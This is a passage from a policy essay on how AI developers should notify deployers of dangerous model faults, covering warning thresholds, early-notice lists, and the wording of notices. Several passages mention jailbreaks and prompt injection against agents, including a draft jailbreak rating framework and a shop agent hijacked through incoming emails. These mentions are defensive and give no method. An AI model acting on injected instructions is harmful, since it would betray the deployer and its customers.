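If failing to warn of a real danger does 19 times as much harm as an unneeded warning, the threshold for warning is a 1/20, or 5%, chance that the danger is real. Waiting for 95% certainty would be right only if an unneeded warning did 19 times as much harm as failing to warn of a real danger.

On day 0 of the invented case, the developer might reasonably give the researcher's email a 10% chance of being right. The engineers' tests might raise this to 90% on day 4, and the committee's review might raise it to 97% on day 9. With a 5% threshold, the developer should have warned the hospital on day 0. The committee's review did not affect whether to warn, though it may have helped the developer decide how to repair the model.

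The AI Act applies similar reasoning to deaths, where the greater harm justifies acting on weaker evidence. The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause, but for most other serious incidents it can wait until a link is at least reasonably likely.

The simple formula favours an early warning in two ways. It assumes that a warning prevents the whole loss. If a warning would prevent only half, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%. The formula also compares warning now with never warning, but a developer that expects a conclusive test result tomorrow should count only the harm that one more day would do. If that harm is 1.9 instead of 19, the developer should warn today only if the danger is more than about 34% likely. Waiting a day for a good test is therefore easier to justify than waiting five days for a meeting.

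A developer that bore all of C but only a tenth of L would also stay silent until the danger was about 34% likely, even if no better evidence was coming.

The formula also helps explain the Fable 5 dispute. Both sides could have accepted that the technique worked and still reached opposite conclusions, because the government thought the possible loss was very large and Anthropic thought it was close to nothing. The government's remedy also meant that a mistake would do a lot of harm. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as commercially costly and reports critics' complaints that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. C would have been much smaller for a notice asking customers to take a simple precaution.

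### When most warnings tell the reader nothing

A low threshold produces many false alarms. If a developer sent 20 warnings about dangers that were each 5% likely, on average 19 would be wrong. The formula includes the burden of unnecessary precautions, but not the chance that deployers stop reading the warnings.

The urgent reports that companies must send during drug trials show how a warning system can fill up with useless messages. Jarow and colleagues (2016), in *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*, report that the FDA's cancer and blood disease office received an average of 17,686 a year from 2006 to 2014, or about 48 a day. They randomly sampled 160 of the reports submitted in 2015 and found that only 22, or 14%, were informative. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 20%.

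According to *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016), more than half of the sampled reports described side effects already listed in the drug's own documents. Only 38 of the 160 met all three of the FDA's conditions: the reaction is serious, it is unexpected, and there is reason to suspect the drug. Sixteen of those 38 described events that doctors would have anticipated anyway, leaving 22.

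The FDA had tried to fix this in 2010 with a rule that clarified which reactions companies should report and told them to look for patterns across patients before reporting events that could not be interpreted from a single case. Jarow and colleagues found that the number of reports per drug application rose slightly afterwards. In Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*, Jarow complained that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often. He and his colleagues blamed differences between countries' rules, unclear thresholds for reporting patterns, and companies' fear of liability. A company may be sued for leaving out a reaction that later proves important, while reporting too much annoys the people who read the reports.

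This is good evidence that a duty to report quickly can produce mostly useless reports, and that clearer instructions may not prevent this. It is weaker evidence against warning on suspicion, because the largest group of bad reports described known side effects, and a higher standard of proof would not have removed them. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a notice that a model sometimes invents facts, or that somebody has found another narrow jailbreak of a familiar kind. A rule could exclude those by requiring notices only about faults that would change what a deployer does. The audit also judged the content of the reports and did not measure whether the useless ones had caused readers to miss a real danger, although Jarow and colleagues warn that this can happen.

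Security teams call the same problem alert fatigue. Their monitoring software can raise so many alarms that staff respond slowly to a real one or ignore it. In 2013, software at the American retailer Target detected intruders, but staff did not act on the alarms before the thieves had copied about 40 million payment card numbers. This doesn't prove that earlier false alarms were the reason staff failed to act. A developer's notices should also be much rarer than automatic alarms, so each is more likely to be read.

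The formula can include this effect. Suppose that each false alarm makes deployers one percentage point less likely to act on the next real warning, and that acting on it would prevent a loss of 19. This adds 0.19 to the loss from a false alarm and raises the threshold only from 5% to about 6%. If each false alarm made them ten points less likely to act, the threshold would be 13%. Fatigue would have to be severe to justify waiting for proof. But a developer whose customers have begun to ignore its notices should worry more about fatigue than one that sends two notices a year.

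### How to start early without flooding deployers

A rule could require less evidence when the possible harm is greater. If a fault could kill someone or stop an essential service, the hours would start with a credible report. For other significant harm, they would start when the developer had reproduced the fault or had other facts supporting a reasonable belief. For minor faults, they could start only after a determination.

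Developers are already working on a common scale for one kind of fault. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for comment until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that assessors give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four measures:

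- how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing models and tools
- how many kinds of cyberattack it helps with
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The totals produce a rating from low to critical, but the score for added capability limits how high or low the rating can go. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same work, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score zero for added capability. The government might still have disagreed, but the two sides could have settled much of the argument by running the same task on other models. The added capability score can also fall over time, even if the jailbreak doesn't change, because newer models raise the baseline.

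The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet, and even a finished version would not be enough for deployers. The draft rates how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, so it has no score for a model that gives children the wrong dose when nobody is attacking it. Assessors also need time to agree on a rating, so the developer should use a provisional rating to decide when to send a notice and correct the rating afterwards.

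Labelling each notice "suspected" or "confirmed" would let developers warn deployers early without claiming too much. "Suspected" would mean that the developer had a credible report or a worrying test result, and "confirmed" that it had reproduced the fault. In the invented case, the hospital would receive a suspected notice by day 3 and could ask a pharmacist to check children's prescriptions. The developer could change the label to confirmed on day 4, without waiting for the committee. California and New York let a developer amend its report to the authorities but don't require it to, and the EU lets a provider file an incomplete report first. Corrections to deployer notices should be compulsory, because a hospital that isn't told a suspicion was wrong will keep making the checks.

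Developers will use the "suspected" label only if it doesn't expose them to more lawsuits. New York's Section 1422 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law but doesn't protect a developer whose honest early report turns out to be wrong. A better rule would treat a warning as no admission of fault, as in blood lookback, and would not punish a mistaken notice if the developer described its evidence honestly and corrected the mistake promptly. It should still allow claims over the defect itself, or a patient's family could lose the right to sue because the developer had sent a notice.

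Developers would also need a reason not to delay the determination. Article 73 is a useful model because its final deadline applies even if the provider is still investigating. A rule for notices could give the developer 72 hours from reasonable belief, and no more than seven days from a credible report unless it has ruled the danger out. If the engineers in the example had never run their tests, the hospital would still have had a notice of a suspected danger by day 7. A regulator could base any fine on the number of days the developer took to send the notice after receiving the facts. The email and the engineers' test results are dated, so the developer would find it hard to claim that it learned of the fault only when the committee met.

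Fining developers heavily for late notices but not at all for useless ones would recreate the problem in drug trials. A regulator could discourage both kinds of notice by recording how many of each developer's warnings of suspected danger later prove correct. A developer that never confirms any is probably protecting itself and burdening its customers with useless notices. The regulator should also question a developer that confirms nearly all of them, because it is probably waiting too long to warn.

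## Which deployers should be told first?

A developer can email 10,000 customers almost as quickly as ten, so it needs to decide whom to tell first only when it can't warn or help them all at once. Its staff can phone only a few dozen customers in an afternoon, a fallback model may not have capacity for everyone, and a weakness that attackers could use may have to stay secret until there is a defence.

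Proposals would first warn significant deployers, whose scale or use makes an unwarned failure especially harmful. A few customers often account for much of the exposure, they have staff who can act on a warning, and a small group is more likely to keep it secret. O'Brien and colleagues would give safety-critical customers priority. They also want developers to write their response plans with any partner that holds a copy of the weights, because that partner may have to restrict its own copy.

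Software security has a similar idea. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told the US Senate on behalf of CERT/CC that warnings should follow the supply chain, going first to the companies whose component contains the flaw and then to the companies that build on it. In rare cases the warning also goes to "major deployers", who install updates for many users.

### Four deployers and four criteria

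Four invented customers of the same developer show how hard it is to say who is significant.

| Deployer | End users | Safety-critical use | Autonomy given to the model | Sells to other deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework app | 20 million pupils | No | None; it only answers questions | No |
| Electricity company | 12 engineers | Yes | High; an agent switches equipment without approval | No |
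| Maker of the prescription checker | 6,000 staff at 300 hospitals | Yes | Low; a doctor signs each prescription | Yes |
| Online shop | 50,000 customers | No | High; an agent reads emails and pays refunds | No |

If the developer ranks deployers by number of end users, the homework app comes first and the electricity company last. The electricity company and the software company come ahead of the other two if it ranks by safety-critical use, and the electricity company and the shop do if it ranks by autonomy. Only the software company sells to other deployers, so a developer that forgot to consider resale might treat it as one small customer and overlook the 300 hospitals it supplies.

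The right order also depends on the fault. Suppose the model gets one child's dose in 200 wrong, and each hospital handles 40 children's prescriptions a day. The software company's customers would then receive a total of 60 wrong doses a day, and the other three deployers would receive none. If the fault is a new kind of prompt injection, the shop is in more immediate danger, because its agent reads emails from strangers and can pay them. The electricity company could suffer far worse damage, but only if an attacker can get its agent to read their text.

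A single score would hide these differences. The developer would do better to record the four facts about each customer in advance and rank the customers when it knows what the fault is. Any customer that puts the model to safety-critical use or sells to other deployers should be on the developer's list to phone, however small it is.

### The Xen list

The closest existing example comes from open-source security. Xen is a free program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, so that a cloud company can rent the same machine to many customers. Anyone can download Xen, so the project has no customer list. Instead, organisations apply to join an advance-notice list, whose members receive confidential warnings before the public does.

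Xen Project's *Security policy* admits public hosting companies, makers of Xen-based systems, distributors of operating systems that support Xen, and large organisations that run it for themselves to its early-warning list. Only the last group has to meet a size threshold, which as a rule of thumb is 300,000 guests. Xen Project's *Security disclosure process discussion update* proposed dropping the word "large" from the rule on hosting companies, and Xen Project's *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted* (2013) confirms that hosts and vendors of any size can now apply. Under similar rules for AI, the maker of the prescription checker would qualify and the electricity company would not. Xen's criteria are good at finding organisations that protect others, but they don't include a test for safety-critical use.

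The project aims to spend one working week preparing a warning and a fix, and then gives members two working weeks before publication. If the fix isn't ready after the first week, it sends members what it knows so far. Until publication, members may tell their customers only that a problem exists, along with its reference number and the planned publication date. They can install the fix early if the project allows it. It normally does, unless a change in how the system behaves might help outsiders rediscover the flaw.

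When companies on the early-notice list install a fix before the flaw is published, they also protect their customers who are not on the list. In December 2015, Fortune (2015) reported that IBM had warned a small number of cloud customers of updates on Tuesday the 15th, and that a smaller host, Linode, had announced similar maintenance. Xen was due to publish the flaws on the 17th. The customers learned that their service would be interrupted, but they learned nothing that would help an attacker.

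In 2014, companies applied to join the Xen Project's list while a serious flaw called XSA-108 was still secret. The project later said this had raised difficult questions about its policy. The policy's change log shows that 27 organisations joined between 26 September and 1 October that year, while the whole list has about 75 today. The team therefore had to check new members when it was busiest. In February 2015 the project clarified how to apply, when members could install fixes and what they could share with each other. An AI developer would do better to register significant deployers before it has anything to warn them about.

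In January 2026, the project also changed who controls late changes to the publication date once members have received a warning. Its security team now decides, instead of the person who found the flaw, which stops members from pressuring that person. A large bank might similarly press an AI developer to delay a public warning until the bank has switched models.

### Fourteen days at most

A second list, linux-distros, serves organisations that build versions of the Linux operating system. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits secrecy to 14 days, recommends less than seven, and says even a few hours' warning may help in extreme cases.

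Its members have less freedom than Xen's. Before publication, they may not tell customers anything or even send them the fix without explanation. If a member leaks information, it must tell the list at once and then investigate. Applicants need at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because the users of a slower organisation would gain little from its early warning. An AI developer could similarly ask whether a deployer has somebody who can change the product at a weekend.

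Openwall asks senders to consider what recipients could reasonably do before publication, which is a good test for AI warnings too. An early warning about prompt injection protects a shop that can require a person to approve refunds. But if a deployer can only wait for the developer's filter, telling it early adds to the risk of a leak without protecting anyone.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in computer processors that let a program read data it should not have access to, including passwords. They were especially dangerous for cloud companies, which run many customers' programs on the same machine. Researchers reported the flaws to Intel and other chipmakers in June 2017. According to SecurityWeek, Google's Project Zero consulted the affected companies and extended the period of secrecy well beyond its usual 90 days because the repairs were so complex. The flaws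 became public on 3 January 2018, about a week earlier than planned.

The chip designer Arm told some of its customers about the Spectre and Meltdown flaws within ten days, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). Data Center Dynamics reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft knew for months, while smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws when they became public.

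The early warning helped Amazon, which began installing workarounds in December, according to The Register's *Amazon* (2018). On the day of publication, Amazon said that only a very small percentage of its virtual machines were still unprotected (AWSInsider, 2018). By the evening of 5 January, AWS stated in *Processor Speculative Execution Research Disclosure* (2018) that all of them were protected from each other.

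DigitalOcean, a smaller competitor, told its customers on 3 January that Intel's "strict embargo" had limited its understanding of the problem. It planned to begin restarting its machines on 5 February and finished on 17 April, 104 days after publication. Early notice would not have saved all of that time, because DigitalOcean believed that Meltdown did not affect its systems and it tested each fix before installing it. This caution also kept it from installing an Intel update that made some computers unstable and that Intel withdrew.

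Several of the companies that got no early notice helped each other. Scaleway, a French hosting company, contacted two competitors, and the group set up a shared Slack channel to exchange information about fixes. Amazon joined later. A manager at Packet, another member, said the group had cut short "a painfully slow game of telephone".

The American government was also left out. MeriTalk quotes Senator John Thune as saying that IBM was the only company to report contacting the government before 3 January. Yet the Chinese companies Alibaba, Lenovo and Huawei already knew, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Intel said it had planned to tell the government, but the news broke first. Even CERT/CC learned of the flaws only when they were made public. The makers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, couldn't tell users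 when to expect a fix, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*.

Some of the repairs were faulty even after six months of secrecy. Manion lists updates that stopped computers from starting, and one for Windows 7 that let any user take complete control of the machine. More testers might have caught some of these faults. He considered the process "reasonably successful" but arguably too concerned with preventing leaks.

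At a Senate hearing in July 2018, Senator Maggie Hassan suggested requiring the government's suppliers to notify the Department of Homeland Security promptly. Senator Thune and the chairman of a House committee also questioned CERT/CC about disclosure practice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*. Linux's developers now have a separate team for hardware flaws that affect many systems, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. Under an earlier version of the documentation, developers accepted a shared memorandum instead of signing individual secrecy agreements, so adding someone to the group did not require a new contract.

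### Is a head start worth the risk?

A larger list is more likely to leak. If each of n members has the same independent chance q of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each member of a list had a 1% chance of leaking the warning, a list of ten would leak in about 10% of cases and a list of 75 in 53%. But CERT/CC's experience suggests the chance is much lower than 1%. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations CERT/CC had warned, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. If the chance were one in 10,000, a list of 75 would leak in less than 1% of cases, but a list of 5,000 would leak in 39%. An AI developer could therefore warn dozens of deployers in confidence, but probably not all of its customers.

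The chance of a leak also grows with time. Information about Meltdown and Spectre began to appear in public in November 2017, and Manion thought a secret that big was unlikely to last. CERT/CC warns more organisations than the chipmakers did and accepts more risk of a leak, and it advises a shorter period of secrecy when many organisations have been told. A long wait can also make a planned head start useless. A Microsoft programme warns some governments five days before publication, but Meltdown and Spectre became public six days ahead of schedule, before that warning was due.

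Large companies may also gain commercially from being warned first. When the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws became public on 3 January 2018, Amazon could tell customers that it had almost finished patching, while DigitalOcean could only say that it was investigating. The same could happen in AI if a developer warned the biggest cloud company that resells its model and left a smaller one to find out from the press. Published criteria for who gets early warnings help, especially if small resellers can qualify, as they can at the Xen Project. Xen also publishes its members' names, so a company can see that a competitor is on the list and apply too. The developer could also adopt the linux-distros mailing list's rule that members may use a warning only for protection, which would forbid a sales team from mentioning it.

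Small deployers that don't supply other deployers would still have to wait. How much this matters depends on whether somebody else can protect them in the meantime. If a cloud company installs a filter early, an online shop using its service benefits without knowing about the weakness. But the shop stays exposed until it is told if the only fix is to change its own agent. Xen Project (2014) addressed a milder version of this problem. It proposed letting hosts that buy Xen from a software supplier test fixes during the secret period, as hosts with their own versions could.

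Secrecy also loses most of its value once attackers know about the weakness. Xen publishes its warning and any fix immediately if somebody is already exploiting a flaw. An AI developer in that position should warn all its customers at once, even if it has no fix.

Developers have no good reason to keep many dangerous faults secret. A model that miscalculates children's doses does harm without an attacker, so a private warning to a few hospitals would only delay the others. The developer should email every affected customer at the same time and use its list to decide whom to phone. A head start makes sense only if attackers could use the weakness and the first recipients can do something about it. Even then, it should fit inside the limit for everyone else. If all deployers must hear within 72 hours, the first group could hear after 24 hours and have two days to prepare, whereas Xen's head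 start of two working weeks would far exceed the limit.

### When the developer doesn't know who uses its model

If a software company buys access to the model through a cloud company, only the cloud company knows who the customer is. The cloud company may not want to share its customer list with a developer that also sells directly and could try to win those customers. It can instead forward the warning itself and tell the developer how many customers used the affected version, without naming them.

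At the other end of the chain, the hospital may not know which model its prescription checker uses. Even the model's name may not be enough for it to recognise that a warning applies. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need these details to fix a fault, but most forms for reporting AI flaws ask only for the model's name. The hospital could require each supplier to keep a list of the models and versions in its product, how the supplier accesses them and the date of each change.

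The developer of a hosted model can also use its own records to see which customer accounts sent requests to the faulty version. When DigitalOcean restarted its machines in 2018, it emailed each customer a list of their affected virtual machines. An AI developer could similarly list the access keys used to call the faulty version in the past month, and the customer could then find the product that used each key.

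The same flaw can affect more than one developer's models. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. A researcher who finds such a flaw often has to fill in a separate form for each company. A deployer that switches developers could therefore move to a model with the same flaw, whose developer doesn't know about it.

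To file a report through FLARE-AI, a researcher fills in one form, with as few as six required answers, and tags the affected model. The system then suggests which developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases should receive the report, and the researcher decides whether to send it. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it automatically. CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face worked with the FLARE-AI team on this exchange of reports.

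The system that Longpre and colleagues designed leaves out deployers. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, but they list no hospital, bank or electricity company among them. They leave for future work how to handle flaws that spread through the supply chain, and they have not yet measured whether the system makes reporting or repairs faster.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that send out flaw reports by subscription. Meta, for example, would receive any report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its own models. A deployer such as a software company could likewise subscribe to the tag for each model in its products, but it should receive only the warning and the recommended precaution, not the full flaw report.

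Subscriptions would be most useful for open-weight models, whose developers, like the Xen Project, have no customer list. A developer of open weights could also take applications for early warning, as Xen does, and give it to the cloud companies that run its model for others, since those companies can protect many deployers at once. The developer would need to warn everyone else through a public notice, a message on the download page and alerts to subscribers. A hospital running a renamed variant would still miss the alert unless whoever altered the model had recorded the original's name.

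National cybersecurity agencies could reach some of the other deployers. In 2021 a software company proposed admitting these agencies to Xen's list because France's agency was in regular contact with many public bodies that used Xen (Schulz, 2021, *Suggested changes to the admission policy of the vulnerability pre-disclosure list*). Xen's policy still has no category for them. A health ministry or hospital association could similarly warn hospitals about a dangerous AI model, provided it already knew whom to contact in each one.

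### Getting the notice down the chain

Each company in the chain fails to reach some of its customers. If the developer, the cloud company and the software company each reach 90% of the customers they should, the warning reaches only 73% of the hospitals (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the developer counts only its own emails, it will see that 90% arrived and miss the later losses.

The developer can limit the losses by giving each notice a reference number and asking every recipient to forward the original text at once to any customer that might be affected, confirm that a person has read it, and report how many customers have confirmed. A software company that passes on the notice can add advice about its own product, but shouldn't delay the warning to write it. Forwarding the original matters because a summary might leave out the faulty version's number. A hospital that hears from two suppliers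 can use the reference number to see that both messages concern the same fault.

Xen requires members to give a shared security address instead of one employee's, so that they still get warnings after that employee leaves. For a safety-critical deployer, the developer should also have a phone number that somebody answers at night. Openwall advises people who report flaws to write again if they hear nothing within 48 hours. That wait is too long under a 72-hour limit, so an AI developer should start phoning unresponsive safety-critical deployers within a few hours and try a second channel for other unresponsive deployers by the next day.

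An automatic reply would not count as confirmation under the standard the FDA applied to Philips. A named person should say whether the product uses the affected version and what precaution is in place. Some customers will never respond. If the model is hosted, the developer can also attach a warning to every answer from the faulty version, or block the dangerous use for accounts that have not confirmed. Blocking a reseller is risky, because the prescription checker could stop working in 300 hospitals that never received the warning.

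## What should the notice say?

A hospital that receives a notice about its prescription checker must quickly work out whether it uses the faulty version, then decide which tasks to restrict, what to use instead and which records to keep. Anthropic's public statement on Fable 5 helped with the first question but hardly at all with the others. A developer can do better by including only information that helps deployers answer such questions.

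### What each part is for

The notice should open with the model's exact name, the version, and every way customers can access it. Many deployers don't choose a specific version; their software requests the latest one, and the developer decides which version that is. So the notice should also give the dates on which such a request would have reached the faulty version. It should list these dates separately for each cloud company, because a reseller may have installed the update days later than the developer did. If the developer knows that some versions are safe, the notice should list those too, so that hospitals using them can tell they are unaffected.

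The notice should next describe the danger and the conditions that produce it, because these details determine how much the deployer has to check. The hospital in the lookback example spent a little over three hours a day checking only children's prescriptions. If it handles 600 prescriptions a day in all and each check takes the same five minutes, a warning about "wrong doses" in general would require 50 hours of checks for each day's prescriptions, more than most hospitals could manage.

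The developer should give its evidence in numbers alongside the label "suspected" or "confirmed". "We saw the mistake in none of 100 tests" is more useful than "we have found no evidence of a problem", because the hospital can see how little testing was done. The developer should be just as careful when it describes harm and misuse. On the first day it can honestly write that it knows of no injuries, but it usually can't write that nobody was injured, since the hospitals haven't searched their records yet.

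A hospital also needs to know what the developer has already done, including what any new filter blocks and what it still lets through. Without this information, the hospital may drop its own checks too early, or spend a day looking for a fault in its own software when the tool starts refusing requests.

The instruction to the deployer matters most, and it needs a deadline, such as "before the next dose" or "by the end of the month". The developer can give an instruction even if it has no fix. CERT/CC knew of no full solution to a flaw that let attackers use other people's servers to flood a victim with traffic, so its advisory recommended filtering outgoing traffic in the meantime. The advisory also gave dates for each supplier. For example, it showed that Oracle heard of the flaw in February 2016 and that Oracle's entry dated from July 2017.

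If the developer recommends a fallback model, the notice should say whether the developer has tested it for the same fault. The first message should ask recipients to keep their logs, because many systems automatically delete old records that a hospital may need to search. The notice should also state what recipients may forward and to whom, give a contact who answers at night, and set a time for the next message, even if there may be nothing new to report.

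In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues point developers to the American rules on recall notices for consumer products, in case a model counts as a consumer product. Those rules require a description of the hazard, any injuries or deaths, and the remedy. They were written for physical goods, so they don't cover fallbacks or logs.

### Three formats to borrow from

The European Commission's consultation page *AI Act* (2025) links to a draft template for reporting serious incidents to national authorities. There appears to be no equivalent for a developer's notice to deployers, but three existing formats cover much of what such a notice would contain.

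Article 33(3) of the GDPR lists what a controller must tell its data protection authority about a breach. The Commission publishes a template for the field safety notices that European device makers send to users. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) is a standard for security advisories that software can read. One kind of CSAF document, VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), gives each version of a product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. The supplier must say what to do about any affected version and give a reason for listing a version as not affected.

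| What a deployer needs | GDPR, Article 33(3) | Field safety notice (European template) | CSAF with VEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, version and access route | No; kinds and rough numbers of people and records instead | Device, model and serial or batch numbers | Exact versions, readable by software |
| Danger and conditions | Nature of the breach and likely consequences | Malfunction, its probability and the risk to patients | Description of the flaw, often with a severity score |
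| Confidence and evidence | No | Background to the problem | "Under investigation" status |
| Harm or misuse so far | No separate item | No separate item | Optional note on known attacks |
| What the sender has done | Yes | Yes | Available fixes |
| What the recipient should do | No | Yes, with a deadline | Yes, for affected versions |
| Tested fallback | No | No | No |
| Logs to keep | No | No | No |
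| What recipients may pass on | No | Yes | Optional label |
| Contact | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Time of next update | No | Yes, if the maker expects one | No; only a history of past changes |

The GDPR list is the weakest model because it is written for an official who supervises the sender. The device template is the best fit, and a developer could adapt it in an afternoon by adding the fallback and the logs. CSAF would suit deployers whose software responds to warnings automatically. But it depends on precise version numbers, and a developer can change a hosted model's filters or instructions without giving it a new one. Developers would have to number those changes too for CSAF to work.

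### One danger in three messages

In the following invented case, a hospital reports wrong doses to the developer at 09:00 on Monday 16 March. The developer sends its first message 24 hours later.

> **Notice 17, message 1: SUSPECTED.** Version 4.2 of Model M may recommend about twice the correct dose for children under 12. The fault does not affect adults. Version 4.2 has run on our own service and at all cloud resellers since 3 March. Yesterday a hospital sent us nine wrong answers, which we have not yet reproduced. We know of no injuries. **Before the next dose, have a pharmacist check every dose that version 4.2 suggests for a child under 12.** Do not switch to version 4.1 for this task, because we have not tested it. Keep all prompts and answers since 3 March, and forward this message to every organisation you supply. Our duty engineer answers the emergency number on your account page.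 We will send the next message on Thursday at 09:00.

By Thursday, 72 hours after the report, the engineers have found the cause of the wrong doses, and one statement in the first message has turned out to be false.

> **Notice 17, message 2: CONFIRMED. Replaces message 1**
>
> We were wrong to tell you that the fault does not affect adults. Version 4.2 sometimes reads a weight in pounds as kilograms, so it can double a weight-based dose for a patient of any age. We reproduced the fault in 41 of 200 tests. Two hospitals have reported overdoses, and both patients have recovered. **Check every weight-based dose now if the record gives the weight in pounds.** Review adults treated since Tuesday first, because message 1 left them out. You can stop checking children whose weight is recorded in kilograms. You may switch to version 4.1, which made no such mistake in 1,000 tests. Keep your logs and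 forward this message. The emergency number has not changed. We will send the next message on Friday 27 March, or sooner if the advice changes.

The final report follows on 27 March.

> **Notice 17, message 3: FINAL REPORT**
>
> Version 4.3 had replaced version 4.2 everywhere by 26 March, and did not repeat the mistake in 3,000 tests. The 3 March update had changed how the model reads tables of measurements. **By 10 April**, search your records from 3 March until you stopped using version 4.2. Look for weight-based doses with weights in pounds, and contact patients who may have had a wrong dose. Your account page lists the dates and times of requests to version 4.2. Hospitals have reported seven overdoses and no deaths. You can end the extra checks once version 4.3 passes your own tests. Call the emergency number if you see the fault again.

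The developer could have avoided the error in the first message. All nine examples came from a children's ward, and somebody turned that into a claim that adults were safe. If the message had said "all nine examples concern children, and we have not tested adults", it would have been true, and a cautious hospital could have checked adults from Tuesday. The correction is still good because it comes at the top, repeats the false statement, and identifies the patients the mistake put at risk.

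A hospital can also use the number of tests to judge how far to trust each fallback. If version 4.1 made the mistake in one of every 333 such answers, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Version 4.3, which passed 3,000 tests, would have had the same chance if it made the mistake in about one of every 1,000 answers. A hospital that handles two such prescriptions a day might accept either version, while a pharmacy chain that handles thousands might keep some checks in place.

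### Which warnings get results?

Nobody appears to have tested different notices on AI deployers. The nearest evidence comes from security researchers who emailed the owners of insecure websites and servers. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, reviewed 15 publications on large warning campaigns and found that the share of recipients who fixed the problem ranged from about 2% in one email campaign to more than 75% in some others.

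One campaign in the review concerned Heartbleed, a flaw in common encryption software that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks after the flaw became public in April 2014, researchers found 588,686 machines that still had it. They left out devices that the owners probably couldn't repair and randomly split the contacts for the rest into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to instructions, and sent the second group the same email on 7 May.

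Within a day, 20.6% of the first group had begun to patch, compared with 10.8% of the group still waiting for the email. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The review gives a final repair rate of 57%, but many of those operators would have acted anyway, so the gap of about 13 percentage points is a better measure of the email's effect. All 17 operators who answered a survey already knew about Heartbleed, but some said their own searches must have missed the machines on the list. The list was the useful part of the warning for operators like these, which supports giving each deployer the access keys and dates that concern it.

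Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) compared ways to send and word security warnings in *You've Got Vulnerability*. They warned operators about exposed industrial controls, misconfigured firewalls, and servers that attackers were using to flood others with traffic. Some warnings went through national response teams or US-CERT, the American team. Others went straight to the operator as a short email, a short email with a link, or a detailed email. The table gives the share of contacts that had fixed at least one machine after two days.

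| Channel | Firewalls | Industrial controls |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed email to the operator | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Through national response teams | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Through US-CERT | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Contacting operators directly clearly worked better. After two weeks, those who got the detailed email had fixed firewalls at 2.4 times the rate of the comparison group, and industrial controls at three times the rate. The evidence that detailed emails work better than short ones is weaker. They did over 50% better after two days, but the gap narrowed later and could have been chance. Only about 17% of those who received a link opened it, which is a good reason to put the instructions in the message.

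Even the best emails led no more than 18% of contacts to act, and none of the messages helped with the flooding servers. Resending the same email a month later made no difference, so a developer that gets no answer should try another channel.

Many warnings fail before anyone can judge the wording. According to *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), only 5.8% of 35,832 reports about insecure websites got through, although owners who did read one fixed the problem about 40% of the time. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, dealt with this by looking up addresses by hand. They wrote to operators of German websites that were leaking private files, by email or by post, and described a possible attack in about half of the messages. A month later, this share of operators had fixed everything:

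| | No attack described | Attack described |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Letter | 64.3% | 51.9% |

Among 304 operators who got no message, the share was 4.3%. Surprisingly, describing an attack made letters less effective. The drop came entirely from the most common and least obviously dangerous kind of leak. Maass and colleagues suggest that the description may have looked like a scammer's pressure tactic, or made the risk seem smaller than a plain instruction did, but they can't explain why emails were unaffected. An AI developer should probably describe the danger in a sentence or two and use the rest of the notice to explain what to do.

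Letters are too slow for a 72-hour notice, but they may have worked partly because people trusted them more. Nine recipients looked up a telephone number the researchers hadn't given them, often to check the message was real. Deployers will have the same doubt about an urgent email that tells them to change a medical tool. Posting the same notice on each deployer's account page would let them check it in a minute.

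#### Are deployers like website owners?

Deployers should be easier to reach than the owners in these studies. Those owners were emailed unexpectedly by strangers, often at wrong addresses, while a developer writes to paying customers who already know its name. Two experiments with an internet provider's own customers are closer to the developer's situation. In *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), the provider cut some customers off from most of the internet until they fixed a flaw. The review reports a repair rate of 86.6% for these customers and 75.1% for those who only got an email. The comparison with the other studies is rough because the flaws differed, but 75% from a plain email is encouraging. It would be much harder to justify cutting off a hospital's prescription checker to get the hospital's attention.

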